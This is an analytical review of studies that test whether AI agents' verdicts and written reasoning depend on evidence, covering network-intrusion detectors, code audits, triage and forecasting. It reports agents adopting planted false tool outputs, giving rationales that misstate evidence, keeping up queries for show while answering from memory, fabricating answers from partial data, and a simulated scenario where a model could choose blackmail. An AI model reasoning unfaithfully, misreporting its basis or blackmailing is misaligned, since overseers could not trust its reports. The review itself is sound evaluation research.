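Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, applied the replay method to an agent's written reasoning. In its formal model, each reasoning step sᵢ depends on the question q and the earlier steps, and the answer a depends on the question and all the steps:

sᵢ = fᵢ(q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁; θ) + εᵢ

a = fₐ(q, s₁, …, sₙ; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and ε for randomness. The tester replaces step sₖ with a contradictory step s′ₖ, written do(sₖ = s′ₖ), and lets the agent write the remaining steps and a new answer a*. The faithfulness score is

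φ = 1 − S(a, a*),

where S is the similarity of the two answers, from 0 to 1. A case counts as a violation if the answers are very similar even though the edit was strong enough that the answer should have changed.

The experiments used one agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Khanzadeh reversed the logic of only its first reasoning step and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge how similar the answers were.

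| Questions | Mean φ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the edited step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave practically the same answer as before. Random variation can't explain such results, because it would make the answers less similar.

The size of the study is unclear. The paper describes a set of 500 questions but gives an overall violation rate of 76.7% for 30 reasoning traces. The rates in the table can't all come from those 30, because a rate that rounds to 96% requires at least 23 cases and one that rounds to 92% requires at least 12, for a total of at least 35.

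Khanzadeh concludes that the written reasoning is often "Reasoning Theater" and that the answer comes from what the model learned in training. That may be true for well-known facts, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The paper reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction and corrected it in a later step, so the answer may have depended on the corrected reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that inserting random text into a model's reasoning often made the rest of it more than 50% longer, even when the model recovered and answered correctly.

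The edit may also be too artificial to change the answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern into a model's reasoning in simulated scenarios where it could resort to blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated itself at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. An unchanged answer after an artificial edit is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning didn't matter.

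In other tasks the written reasoning matters a lot. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave agents a small file system and told them to archive the unlocked files and leave the locked ones alone. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, had the model reason about each history, and then swapped the reasoning between the two.

| Qwen3-8B, 114 pairs | Reasoning written for "locked" | Reasoning written for "unlocked" |
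|---|---|---|
| History says the file is locked | Moved it in 0 pairs | Moved it in 43 pairs |
| History says the file is unlocked | Moved it in at most 2 pairs | Moved it in 45 pairs |

With the reasoning held fixed, changing the record changed the decision in at most two pairs. But when the model reasoned afresh about each history, changing the record raised the number of moves from 0 to 45. The record affected the action almost entirely through the reasoning. A tester who changed the record only after the model had finished reasoning would wrongly conclude that it hardly mattered. (In a harder version, where the lock had changed since the history first stated it, the result held for Qwen3-8B but not for the other model, Qwen3.5-9B.)

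So a verdict can depend on an agent's reasoning without depending on any record. For example, an agent might write "this server runs backups at night" without having looked it up, then close an alert because of that sentence. An agent might also react to a record that its reasoning never mentions. Khanzadeh altered no retrieved documents, and GPT-4o could probably answer the general-knowledge and science questions from training. An investigating agent can't know from training who logged in to a particular laptop last night, so we can't infer from the 92 and 96% how often it would ignore its logs.

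Thoughts and search results can also matter at different times. In *Agent-Omit*, Ning, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed either one thought or one search result from a simulated shopping task and let Qwen3-8B continue. Removing a thought did the most harm in the first and last turns. Removing a search result did the least harm in some of the middle turns, but removing later ones clearly reduced accuracy.

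### Queries that continue after the agent judges them useless

Even a long list of queries may contain little that shaped an agent's answer. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents HotpotQA questions and a search tool that could fail without warning by returning paragraphs from unrelated questions. They asked whether the latest result was useful or useless on a separate copy of the conversation, which the agent never saw again.

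The agents called 97 to 100% of a failing tool's results useless wherever they recorded these judgments, but most agents kept searching. After five such results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one unprompted, although it got 114 right when the researchers forced it to answer at that point.

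The agents' own estimates of success don't consistently support the explanation that they kept searching because they expected the next search to work. Llama-3.1-8B rated answering immediately as the better option at 595 points, but answered at only 32 of them. Losing count doesn't explain it either, because showing the three smallest models a running total of their useless results didn't make them stop based on it.

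Telling these three models that they had eight actions and that an unanswered question counted as wrong made them answer. With a failing tool, 51 to 79% of those answers came on the eighth and last action. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit, the answers moved to the sixteenth action, and the models made about twice as many tool calls but succeeded no more often. The number of queries depended on the limit in the instructions, and none of the results could have supplied the answer. Without help, only Claude Sonnet 5 partly followed the evidence, stopping more often after a longer run of failures.

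A reader of such a log would see a series of apparently relevant queries followed by an answer. The queries really ran, but the model answered from memory or guessed.

However, a result that an agent judges useless may still have affected the investigation. For example, an agent might call a log entry useless because it shows no sign of an attack, but still use the laptop name from that entry in its next query. A tester can check for this by removing everything the agent called useless and replaying the investigation from the first removal. If the agent then searches the wrong machine, at least one of the removed results affected the investigation.

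## Threat investigation with faulty tools: verdicts that follow the number of agreeing detectors

A tool can also return a wrong result. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) tests how language models classify network traffic when some of their detectors give false reports.

The traffic comes from CIC-IDS2017, a recording of ordinary activity and staged attacks on a laboratory network. Each item is a flow, which summarizes one connection between two machines and is either benign or one of five kinds of attack. Four detectors each classify the flow and report a confidence. Three identify the kind of traffic and are right more than 99% of the time. The fourth only labels the flow as benign or anomalous, and is right 81% of the time. A language model reads the four reports, with a note on each detector's type and training data, and either names the kind of traffic or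 abstains, which passes the flow to a human analyst.

The model has no access to the traffic and doesn't choose any queries, so the task covers only the last step of an investigation. It is a good test of whether the verdict depends on the evidence, because the model can't have learned in training what a particular connection was.

Zhang made one, two or three detectors report the same wrong answer, either missing an attack or raising a false alarm. The table gives results for the two main models on 210 flows per condition. (The ranges cover two versions, one where the same detectors stayed faulty and one where the faulty ones varied from flow to flow.)

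| Faulty detectors | Qwen2.5-7B correct | Qwen2.5-7B adopted the false answer | Llama-3.1-8B correct | Llama-3.1-8B adopted the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | | 97% | |
| 1 | 64–72% | 2% | 50–54% | 0% |
| 2 | 29–34% | 17–19% | 16–21% | 7–10% |
| 3 | 7–8% | 49–52% | 0% | 39–40% |

A single faulty detector lowered accuracy by 28 to 47 percentage points, mostly because the models abstained. They also abstained when no detector was faulty. On 300 flows where working detectors disagreed, Llama abstained 63% of the time, although a simple vote weighted by each detector's known reliability was right on at least 99% of them. Asking the models to reason step by step helped Llama when one detector was faulty, but when three were faulty, it raised the share of false answers adopted to between 50 and 61%.

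### Why a false report tests dependence better than a missing one

When detectors agree, their reports are redundant, so deleting one would probably have changed few verdicts. Altering three of the four reports raised the probability that Qwen would give one particular wrong answer from 0 to about 0.5. Noise can't explain this increase, because Qwen was right on every flow when all four reports were unaltered. A general reaction to missing or conflicting evidence could explain the abstentions, but not the shift towards the answer that Zhang had planted.

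These models abstained when they were unsure. With two faulty detectors, when the evidence was most evenly divided, they adopted the false answer at most 19% of the time. This matters because the false answer for an attack was always "benign", so a model that said "benign" whenever it was unsure would also seem to follow the false reports.

Other experiments compare false evidence with missing evidence directly. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept an agent's instructions and tools the same and changed only what its searches returned. On a fact-checking task, Qwen2.5-7B was right 84.2% of the time with the proper evidence, 67.1% with none, and 11.0% with passages from the wrong pages. Removing the evidence lowered accuracy by only 17 points, so a tester who did nothing else would have concluded that the agent mostly relied on what it already knew. Misleading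 evidence lowered accuracy by 73 points. But the misleading evidence has to persist, because on a question-answering task the same model recovered most of its score when only the early results were misleading and later searches returned good evidence.

The fall in accuracy alone doesn't show what agents answered instead, so Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, planted a specific wrong answer in each tool's output, as in the detector study. Across 14 models, agents adopted a plausible wrong answer from a web search 68.0% of the time. Believing a search engine is often reasonable, but agents still adopted the planted answer 56.4% of the time on questions the model had answered correctly without any tool.

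Missing output can even make an agent more candid. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) injected faults into agents' tools. They found that agents tended to admit failure when a tool refused access outright, but gave confident wrong answers in up to 38% of runs when the fault returned partial data.

### Counting detectors

Zhang also read the models' rationales. When a model abstained on a flow with false reports, 94% of the rationales cited the conflict between detectors, even when three of the four agreed. When it adopted the false answer, 95% cited how many detectors agreed. Zhang concludes that the verdict "is a function of how many tools agree".

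The results support a weaker claim. The models adopted the false answer more often as more detectors reported it, so the number clearly mattered and these rationales named a real cause. But a plain majority vote would have adopted the false answer every time with three faulty detectors, and the models did so only about half the time. The detectors' stated confidence mattered too. With one faulty detector in every case, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 1% of flows when that detector reported a confidence of 0.5, on 13% at 0.99, and on 25 to 34% when its confidence matched that of its correct reports, which was usually near certainty. An analyst who read only that the detectors conflicted would miss this. (Zhang doesn't say how many of the rationales also mentioned confidence.)

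Counting how many detectors agree is a poor method when they may share a fault. Three agreeing reports are worth three if their errors are independent, but only one if they always make the same mistakes. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measured how newer models handle the cases in between. The models received three reports from each of two sources and were told how strongly the reports from one source depended on each other. Each report was right 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports are worth 1.70 independent ones, which is the weight Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them. Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them at 2.64, and it counted three exact copies as 2.91 reports when they were worth 1.

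The best current models can therefore avoid this mistake when they know how the reports are related. A security agent usually doesn't know this, and telling a weaker model may not help. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two small models judging news claims accepted far more false ones when the number of reports rose from one to three, and ignored a note that the copies came from a single source. Gemini 2.5 Pro did take the note into account.

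Zhang's largest model had 14 billion parameters, so a current commercial agent would probably do better than the accuracy figures suggest. But size alone doesn't remove the problem. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen abstained more than the 7-billion one at every confidence level. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents a single trained classifier for sorting research papers. The agents agreed with it 60% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 98% of the time at 7 billion. The largest agent could also have asked for a score designed to flag doubtful labels, but in 83% of cases it made only one call, for the label. Yang and colleagues tested much stronger models and found that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted plausible but false search answers about half the time.

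### A check that the detectors cannot influence

Zhang's remedy, Conflict-Aware Evidence Verification (CAV), brings in evidence that doesn't pass through the detectors.

1. The four detectors vote with equal weight. The software ignores their stated confidence, since a faulty detector can report any confidence it likes.
2. The software compares the flow's raw measurements with those of known flows and computes a trust score for each possible answer.
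3. If at most one detector dissents and the trust score agrees with the vote, the software accepts the vote without calling a language model.
4. Otherwise either a fixed rule or a language model decides, using the trust score.

For a flow x and a possible answer y, the trust score is

T(x, y) = (distance from x to the nearest known flow of any other kind) / (distance from x to the nearest known flow of kind y).

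A score above 1 means the flow looks more like y than like anything else. The challenger in AIDA saw only the records the first component had collected.

With three faulty detectors, language models using this check were right on 84 to 88% of flows, compared with at most 8% before, and the fixed rule was right on 80 to 83%. With two faulty detectors, the language models were right on about 90% of flows, while the fixed rule made no mistakes with two or fewer.

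These gains reflect the accuracy of the check more than the procedure around it. Choosing the kind of the nearest known flow was right 100% of the time in every condition. The models had this correct answer and still got about one flow in seven wrong when three detectors were faulty. When Zhang deliberately mislabelled 5 to 30% of the known flows, the check's accuracy fell to between 90 and 59%. With one faulty detector or none, the whole system then did about as badly as the check, even overruling four correct detectors. The recording also comes from one small network in 2017, and Zhang split it at random, so the known flows closely resemble the test flows. A check of this kind would rarely be so accurate in a real SOC.

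### Rationales that cite the right evidence for the wrong answer

An earlier version of CAV gave the language model more information, including which measurements had influenced one of the detectors. In 307 cases the model adopted the false answer. The trust score from the nearest-neighbour check favoured the true answer in all 307, yet 88% of the model's rationales cited the check as support for the false one. In one rationale, the model wrote that the "nearest-neighbour check supports Benign over DDoS", but the flow was a DDoS attack (a flood of traffic from many machines) and its trust score favoured DDoS.

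The published rates imply that the 307 cases came from about 2,520 verdicts, so roughly one verdict in nine cited the check backwards. This error was less common in the simpler version described above. Models adopted the false answer in 100 cases there, 94 of them by Llama, and 91% of those rationales cited the check.

The agent ran the check, got a real result, and cited it in the rationale, so an analyst who compared the rationale with a log of the steps would find nothing missing. To see that the score contradicted the verdict, the analyst would have to look it up and know how to read it.

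Zhang thinks that the models misread the score, but they might instead have settled on the answer that most detectors gave and then described the check to fit. In a later experiment on the same flows, Zhang rewrote the check's result as a plain statement, such as "supports DoS", and required the model to repeat which answer the check supported before giving its verdict. The number of false answers adopted fell from 307 to 2. In both remaining cases, the model repeated the check's result correctly and then overruled it because two detectors agreed with high confidence. If the models had been ignoring the check in favour of the majority, there should have been many more such cases. But the new procedure also made the models write down the right answer just before deciding, which may have changed how they decided. Zhang designed the experiment after seeing the failures and treats the result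 as a hypothesis.

In other settings, a correct statement in the reasoning is less likely to prevent a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues found that in 64 to 73% of the runs where two Qwen models adopted a false result from a code-running tool, the reasoning had already stated the correct value. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, asked models to judge a proposed solution to a logic problem and, in separate trials, to solve the problem with the same proposal in view. When solving, the models adopted between 93 and 100% of the invalid proposals that they correctly rejected when judging. When the researchers changed a model's answer by intervening in its internal computation, its stated judgement of the proposal could change afterwards to match. A model may therefore describe the evidence to fit an answer it has already chosen.

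Real citations can also fail to support a verdict without contradicting it. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, asked models whether pieces of code contained a security flaw. Claude Sonnet 5 declared both a function and its repaired version vulnerable, citing the same entry in a public register of known flaws each time. The entry exists, but evidence that leads to the same verdict on both versions can't be a good reason for either verdict.

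The percentages for Zhang's rationales need some caution because Zhang classified the rationales and describes no second reader. For the 307 cases, the trust score determines which answer the check favoured, so only the reading of each rationale required judgement. The 94% and 95% figures are harder to assess because the paper doesn't give the number of rationales they are based on.

The false reports were also artificial, and real faults may be more persuasive. Kawada and Kellis found that models accept a wrong answer more readily when they were already inclined to give it. False reports designed without regard to these inclinations could therefore understate the effect of real faults.

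### Assurances and warnings in code audits

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied whether the direction of a false report matters. Models audited C and C++ functions for security flaws, and each function came in a vulnerable version and a repaired one. The models also received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The study covers 916 such pairs, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

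The notes describe risky operations, such as reading from a list at a position supplied by a user. A note can give an assurance (the code checks the position first) or a warning (it doesn't). Liu and Gao wrote false assurances for vulnerable functions and false warnings for repaired ones, then compared each with true notes about the same operations. Reading the code was enough to show that a note was false.

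Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by about 2 points, which could be chance. False assurances lowered the share of vulnerable functions that the model deepseek-chat found, from 75% with true notes to 64%. False warnings raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, although they should have lowered it if the model had believed them.

To compare models with different leanings, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

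assurance shift = P(safe given false assurance) − P(safe given true notes)

warning shift = P(vulnerable given false warning) − P(vulnerable given true notes)

Across seven further models, the average assurance shift was +0.11 and the average warning shift was −0.06. The mean difference between the two was +0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24). Liu and Gao wrote down this prediction before running the models.

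The negative warning shift shows that a false report can move a verdict away from what the report claims. The model read that a check was missing, looked for it, found it, and became more confident that the function was safe. Counting only the verdicts that matched the planted claim would have missed this effect.

The models' answers suggest that false assurances work differently from false warnings because an assurance gives the model a reason to stop looking. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances, often repeating an assurance as fact and moving on. These are minimum rates from an automatic search for certain phrases. Two language models also labelled a sample of answers from the DeepSeek models, and their labels imply that the DeepSeek models as a group rejected 70 to 81% of false warnings and 43 to 50% of false assurances. In a security alert,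 a tool's statement that an address belongs to the company's own scanner might also give the model a reason to stop looking.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), Shahriar, Cai and colleagues found no such asymmetry when they gave models only a label saying that an earlier scan had marked the code as safe or vulnerable. The label changed how readily models flagged the code, and shifted correct detections and false alarms by nearly equal amounts. Unlike these labels, Liu and Gao's notes named a line of code to check.

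Showing that a check is absent may be harder than finding one that exists. Liu and Gao tested this by asking deepseek-chat to verify each claim in a separate call.

| Claim | Share that the model judged false |
|---|---|
| False assurance | 76% |
| True assurance | 2% |
| False warning | 79% |
| True warning | 45% |

When asked to, the model refuted false assurances about as often as false warnings. It was much better at telling true from false among assurances than among warnings, because it also rejected nearly half of the true warnings. During an ordinary audit, it therefore failed to check the assurances, even though it was better at judging them. Difficulty may still explain part of the gap, because the model refuted every false claim in 48 of 57 functions with false warnings but in only 36 of 57 with false assurances.

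### Getting a model to check an assurance

Liu and Gao then presented the same notes in several ways. The table shows how each presentation changed the share of vulnerable functions found despite false assurances.

| Change | Model | Functions | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurances reworded as claims to verify | deepseek-chat | Original set | +18 |
| The same | deepseek-chat | New set | +8, could be chance |
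| Cited line of code printed beside the note | deepseek-chat | Original set | No effect |
| Model gives its own verdict before seeing the notes | deepseek-chat | Development set | +5 |
| Separate call checks the claims and drops the refuted ones | deepseek-chat | Development set | +6 |
| Separate call checks the claims and lists the refuted ones | deepseek-chat | Development set | +13 |
| The same | deepseek-chat | Final test | +12 |
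| The same | qwen-plus | Final test | +6, could be chance |

Rewording looked like the best of four options until Liu and Gao repeated it on new functions. They had chosen it and measured it on the same 83 functions, so luck probably inflated the first result. The failure of printing the cited line is more surprising, because the line plainly didn't contain the check that the note claimed, and the models still didn't use the contradiction. Models evidently don't always compare a claim with the source shown next to it.

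Committing to a verdict first, a technique that reduces people's over-reliance on automated advice, did little against false assurances but made true notes slightly more useful.

Separate verification has the best evidence behind it, because Liu and Gao fixed the method and the hypothesis before the final test. It raised the share of vulnerable functions that deepseek-chat found from 54% to 66%, without reducing accuracy when the notes were true. False assurances had lowered detection on these functions by only about 6 points, so the method more than made up for the harm. Part of the gain may have come from the list of refuted claims, because stating that the code contradicts a claimed check warns of a flaw in that exact place, and deepseek-chat responds to warnings by looking there. That would also explain why listing the refuted claims worked better than silently dropping them.

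## Medicine and forecasting: how far evidence moves a stated probability

If an agent returns only "malicious" or "benign", a tester can't see changes in its confidence that are too small to flip the verdict. Suppose removing a login record lowers the agent's estimate of an attack from 95% to 70%. The verdict is "malicious" both times, so a tester who counts flips would record no effect. Lan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence Vanishes*, make the same point about medical image models. They measure how much the right answer's score exceeds that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, with and without the relevant part of the image.

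A probability can also take fewer runs to test. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran a news forecaster twice on the same 500 questions with nothing altered, and its forecasts differed by 0.06 on average. If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, a single forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.053. Measuring a shift with a standard error of 0.025 then takes about 2 × 0.053² / 0.025² = 9 forecasts in each condition. The invented login example needed about 350 runs for the same precision with yes-or-no verdicts. (Each of these forecasts is the median of five samples, so the fairer comparison is 45 with 350.)

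Noise in the forecasts still matters when judging the effect of evidence. Between the two unaltered runs, 12% of forecasts crossed 50%. Adding five balanced articles on the topic, which should have made little difference, raised the same forecaster's average forecast by 0.036.

### A chest X-ray agent with a fixed update rule

In *Learning to Seek Evidence*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built an agent that estimates the probability that a chest X-ray shows a given condition, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. A small model that reads both images and text chooses the agent's steps.

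1. The agent starts with an initial probability, p.
2. It can probe the image, which means calling a separate tool. The tool returns a score for the condition and sometimes the region of the image behind that score.
3. Software updates the probability with a weighted average, where α is a fixed weight: new p = (1 − α) × old p + α × score.
4. The agent probes again or finishes. On finishing it can keep p, push it closer to 0 or 1, or abstain by answering 0.5.

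An agent that never probes has to return its initial probability. The log therefore contains every number that went into the answer.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the evidence mattered by taking the 77 cases in which the best version of their agent had adopted evidence, masking the region it had used, and running the agent again. The Brier score, where lower is better, rose from 0.441 to 0.470. They conclude that the evidence was causally integral to the decision and that the agent's reasoning is faithful.

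The update rule guarantees part of this result. The software changes p by α times any change that masking causes in the tool's score, however the model interprets the evidence. This helps auditors, who can recompute the answer from the log. But the test can't show that the model reasoned from the evidence, because the model only decides when to probe and when to finish.

It is also unclear how masking the region had its effect. When Huang and colleagues tested the tool alone, masking its chosen region changed its score by 0.000 because it picked another region. Their best version took its scores from a source they describe as non-visual, and masking an image can't change a non-visual score. The model also sees the image, so the mask may have changed its initial estimate or its choice of steps. The version that used the tool's visual score had a Brier score of 0.499, slightly worse than the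 0.491 of an agent that never probed.

The agent test also lacks a control for the effect of covering any part of an image. Huang and colleagues ran this control on the tool, using regions that human annotators had marked. The score fell by 0.133 when they masked the marked region and by 0.084 when they masked a random one, so nearly two thirds of the drop came from masking any region. *MedLVR* (2026), a study of another medical image model, includes this control in its test of the final answer. Masking the expert-marked region lowered accuracy by 10.7 percentage points more than masking a random region of the same size (95% interval 6.7 to 14.8).

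Huang and colleagues give no uncertainty interval for their figure of 0.029. Over 77 cases it adds up to 2.2, so two cases going from completely right to completely wrong would account for nearly all of that total.

The Brier score is also an indirect measure of dependence. Masking good evidence worsens the score and masking misleading evidence improves it, so the average score can stay the same even if every probability moved a long way. The average size of the change in p would have measured dependence directly.

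The agent's headline gain has a similar weakness. Huang and colleagues report an 18% improvement in the Brier score, from 0.491 without probing to 0.403. But the same table lists a score of 0.401 for a method labelled only "Baseline", which also doesn't use probing. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, better than all three.

Both non-probing rows have a calibration error equal to their Brier score, as happens when a model nearly always answers 0% or 100%. Anything that pulls such a model's answers towards the middle improves its score. For example, if a model answers 0% for every image and half of the images show the condition, its Brier score is 0.50. Averaging each answer with a constant 50% makes every answer 25% and improves the score to (0.25² + 0.75²) / 2 = 0.31, without using any information from the images. Some of the 18% may have arisen this way.

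### Emergency triage at five points in a conversation

In an emergency department, a triage nurse talks to each patient and assigns an urgency level, from 1 (needs life-saving treatment immediately) to 5 (least urgent). Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models increasingly long portions of such conversations and asked for an urgency level after each one. The first portion was the opening four utterances, which contain the patient's main complaint. Later portions added 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the remaining conversation, which includes vital signs and medical history.

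Language models had written 425 of the conversations from real hospital records, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50. The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (average squared distance between the model's level and the correct one) / (the same average if the model's levels were shuffled among the patients).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table gives each model's results for the 425 conversations and its score when it read the complete hospital record instead.

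| Model | Complete record | After the opening complaint | After the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 |

No model got detectably better after the opening complaint. The two Qwen models got worse, and the other changes could be due to chance. Turning on the models' reasoning modes didn't make them improve over the course of the conversation either. The 50 clinician-written conversations show no detectable change in either direction, but a test on so few could easily have missed a moderate one.

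The later parts of the conversations contained useful information, judging by how well clinicians did. Three clinicians read 50 of the simulated conversations and could either commit to a level at each point or wait for more. They mostly waited, and reached κ values of 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943. The best model given the same choice reached 0.295. But each clinician gave only one level per conversation, so we don't know how well they would have done after four utterances.

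Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the opening complaint, but their deletion test supports this less well than their title suggests. Deleting the first four utterances lowered κ by 0.03 to 0.21 at the first point but by only 0.01 to 0.09 at the end, where the drop was statistically clear for just three of the six models. The models could also guess the complaint fairly well from the rest of the conversation, so the opening was largely redundant evidence by the end.

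For the four models with public weights, Srirag and colleagues also recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct level. They report this as surprisal, −ln(probability), which is higher when the probability is lower. Average surprisal over the 425 conversations rose for all four models. For Qwen-3.5-9B it rose from 2.22 to 2.96, which corresponds to a typical probability falling from 11% to 5%. A model that gave every level an equal 20% would have scored 1.61.

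So the later evidence did affect these models, mostly by lowering the probability they gave the correct level. From the urgency levels alone, Gemma-4-31B would have seemed almost unaffected. The rise in surprisal doesn't necessarily mean that the models moved towards new wrong answers. Surprisal penalizes confident errors heavily, so it would also rise if the models had become more certain of wrong levels they already preferred.

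### Asking for a verdict before the first query

The same method can test whether an investigating agent reaches its conclusion before it investigates. After each step, the tester copies the agent's context, asks the copy for a verdict and a probability, and discards the copy. This takes one short extra call per step and doesn't require altering any records. An agent's searches contribute little to its verdicts if its copy answers "benign, 95%" before the first query and the agent ends with the same verdict in nearly every case, including those where its searches uncovered a real attack.

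Using a copy is important because models respond to their own earlier estimates. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to estimate the risk that intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They kept the patient data the same but changed the previous estimate that the model saw. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26.2 percentage points. If a tester left the provisional verdicts in the agent's context, those verdicts could cause the persistence that the test is meant to detect.

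In a single case, a verdict that never changes may be fine, since some alerts are obvious from the start. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) counts an agent as settling prematurely only if it settles before seeing evidence that would have changed its path. The tester therefore needs many cases, including some where the logs contradict the first impression.

In other tasks, models can make good use of evidence as it accumulates. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, revealed 1,050 medical cases one observation at a time and read the models' probabilities for ten possible diagnoses from a copy of the context. Once the evidence was enough to identify the right diagnosis, the nine models gave it an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86. That average excludes runs that had already ended, and Qwen3-8B had submitted a diagnosis too early in 99.1% of cases. When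 Feng and colleagues made the models wait, accuracy in the cases with early submissions rose by 29.6 to 48.4 points, so those models could use the evidence but often answered before they had it.

The order of the evidence also affects how quickly the stated probability moves. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), the probability of the correct diagnosis rose by 0.298 over the first three pieces of evidence when the researchers put the most useful ones first. It rose more slowly when the model chose what to look for. An agent's provisional verdicts may therefore stay flat because it searched badly, even if it would have responded to better records.

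A rising probability can also come from one-sided searching. *CLIMB* (2026) simulated consultations with patients who had several conditions, and used a fresh model call at each turn to judge only the evidence collected so far. The first diagnosis led an equally severe second one by 8 points at the start and by 16 when the questions ended, but the intervals are wide (3 to 13 and 2 to 29), so the growth is uncertain. If an agent's first guess determines which questions it asks, its final verdict can depend on evidence that itself depends on that guess. The probability in its provisional verdicts would then rise steadily, as it might in a sound investigation.

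### News forecasts with one article removed

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed individual news articles from a model's prompt to see whether its forecast and written reasoning changed. The model has 8 billion parameters, and its developers had trained it to forecast events. It reads a question and several news articles, writes out its reasoning, and gives an answer with a probability that the answer is right.

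Sarfati and colleagues took 354 questions and removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 pairs of original and altered prompts. They averaged the stated probability for each prompt over three runs. In 460 pairs (35%), removing the article changed the average by more than 0.05. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the written reasoning showed "no change", which they call stealth influence.

The researchers counted the reasoning as showing "no change" if its wording was at least as similar between the original and altered runs as it was among the three original runs. The 23% is therefore the share of high-impact removals after which the wording varied no more than it does between ordinary reruns. It doesn't measure how often the model used an article without mentioning it, because a single altered sentence might not register as a change, and in the other 77% the wording changed but may still not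 have revealed the article's influence.

The probabilities also need a noise floor, a measure of how much they vary between identical runs, and Sarfati and colleagues don't report one. If one run's stated probability has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard deviation of s × √(2/3). With s = 0.066, about 35% of the differences would exceed 0.05 by chance alone, the same share they found. The model ran at a fairly random setting, so an s of that size is plausible.

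Noise of this kind would look like hidden influence. Even if an article made no difference, the probability might move by 0.06 between the two sets of runs, while the wording varied only as much as usual. Such a pair would count as high-impact with no change in the reasoning up to about half of the time, so around 210 such pairs among the 460 could produce all 107 cases. Running the original prompts in two separate sets of three would show how many such pairs there are.

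The measure can also miss real effects because it tracks only the stated probability, not which answer it applies to. If removing an article made the model switch answers but still state 60%, the measured change would be zero.

In the opposite test, the researchers inserted one misleading article, written by a Claude model, into each of 489 questions. The forecaster adopted the article's evidence and cited it in 81.2% of questions, and mentioned the article but resisted it in 14.7%. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it in only 12 questions, which is 2.5% of all questions and 2.9% of those where it adopted the evidence.

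The 2.9% and 23% figures measure different things, as Sarfati and colleagues partly acknowledge, so comparing them does not show that models disclose the influence of false evidence more often than that of real evidence. For insertions, a language model judged whether the reasoning cited the article, and a mention in one of three runs was enough. For removals, a program compared wording. A fair comparison would use a language model judge for both, checking whether the original reasoning had cited each article that later turned out to matter.

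### What the model's internal activations added

Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether the forecaster's answer would turn out to be right. On 3,020 test runs, the probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. When the stated probability was 93%, the answer was right 70% of the time.

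The probe was no better than the stated probability at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, the probe ranked the right answer higher 75.6% of the time, and the stated probability did so 75.8% of the time. The improvement was therefore in the scale of the numbers, which the probe had learned from known outcomes. The stated probabilities had received no such correction. Correcting them too, for example by mapping "93%" to 70%, might have closed much of the gap. In a separate test on mathematics, with a model trained to state its confidence well, stated confidence with this kind of correction had a lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 versus 0.143).

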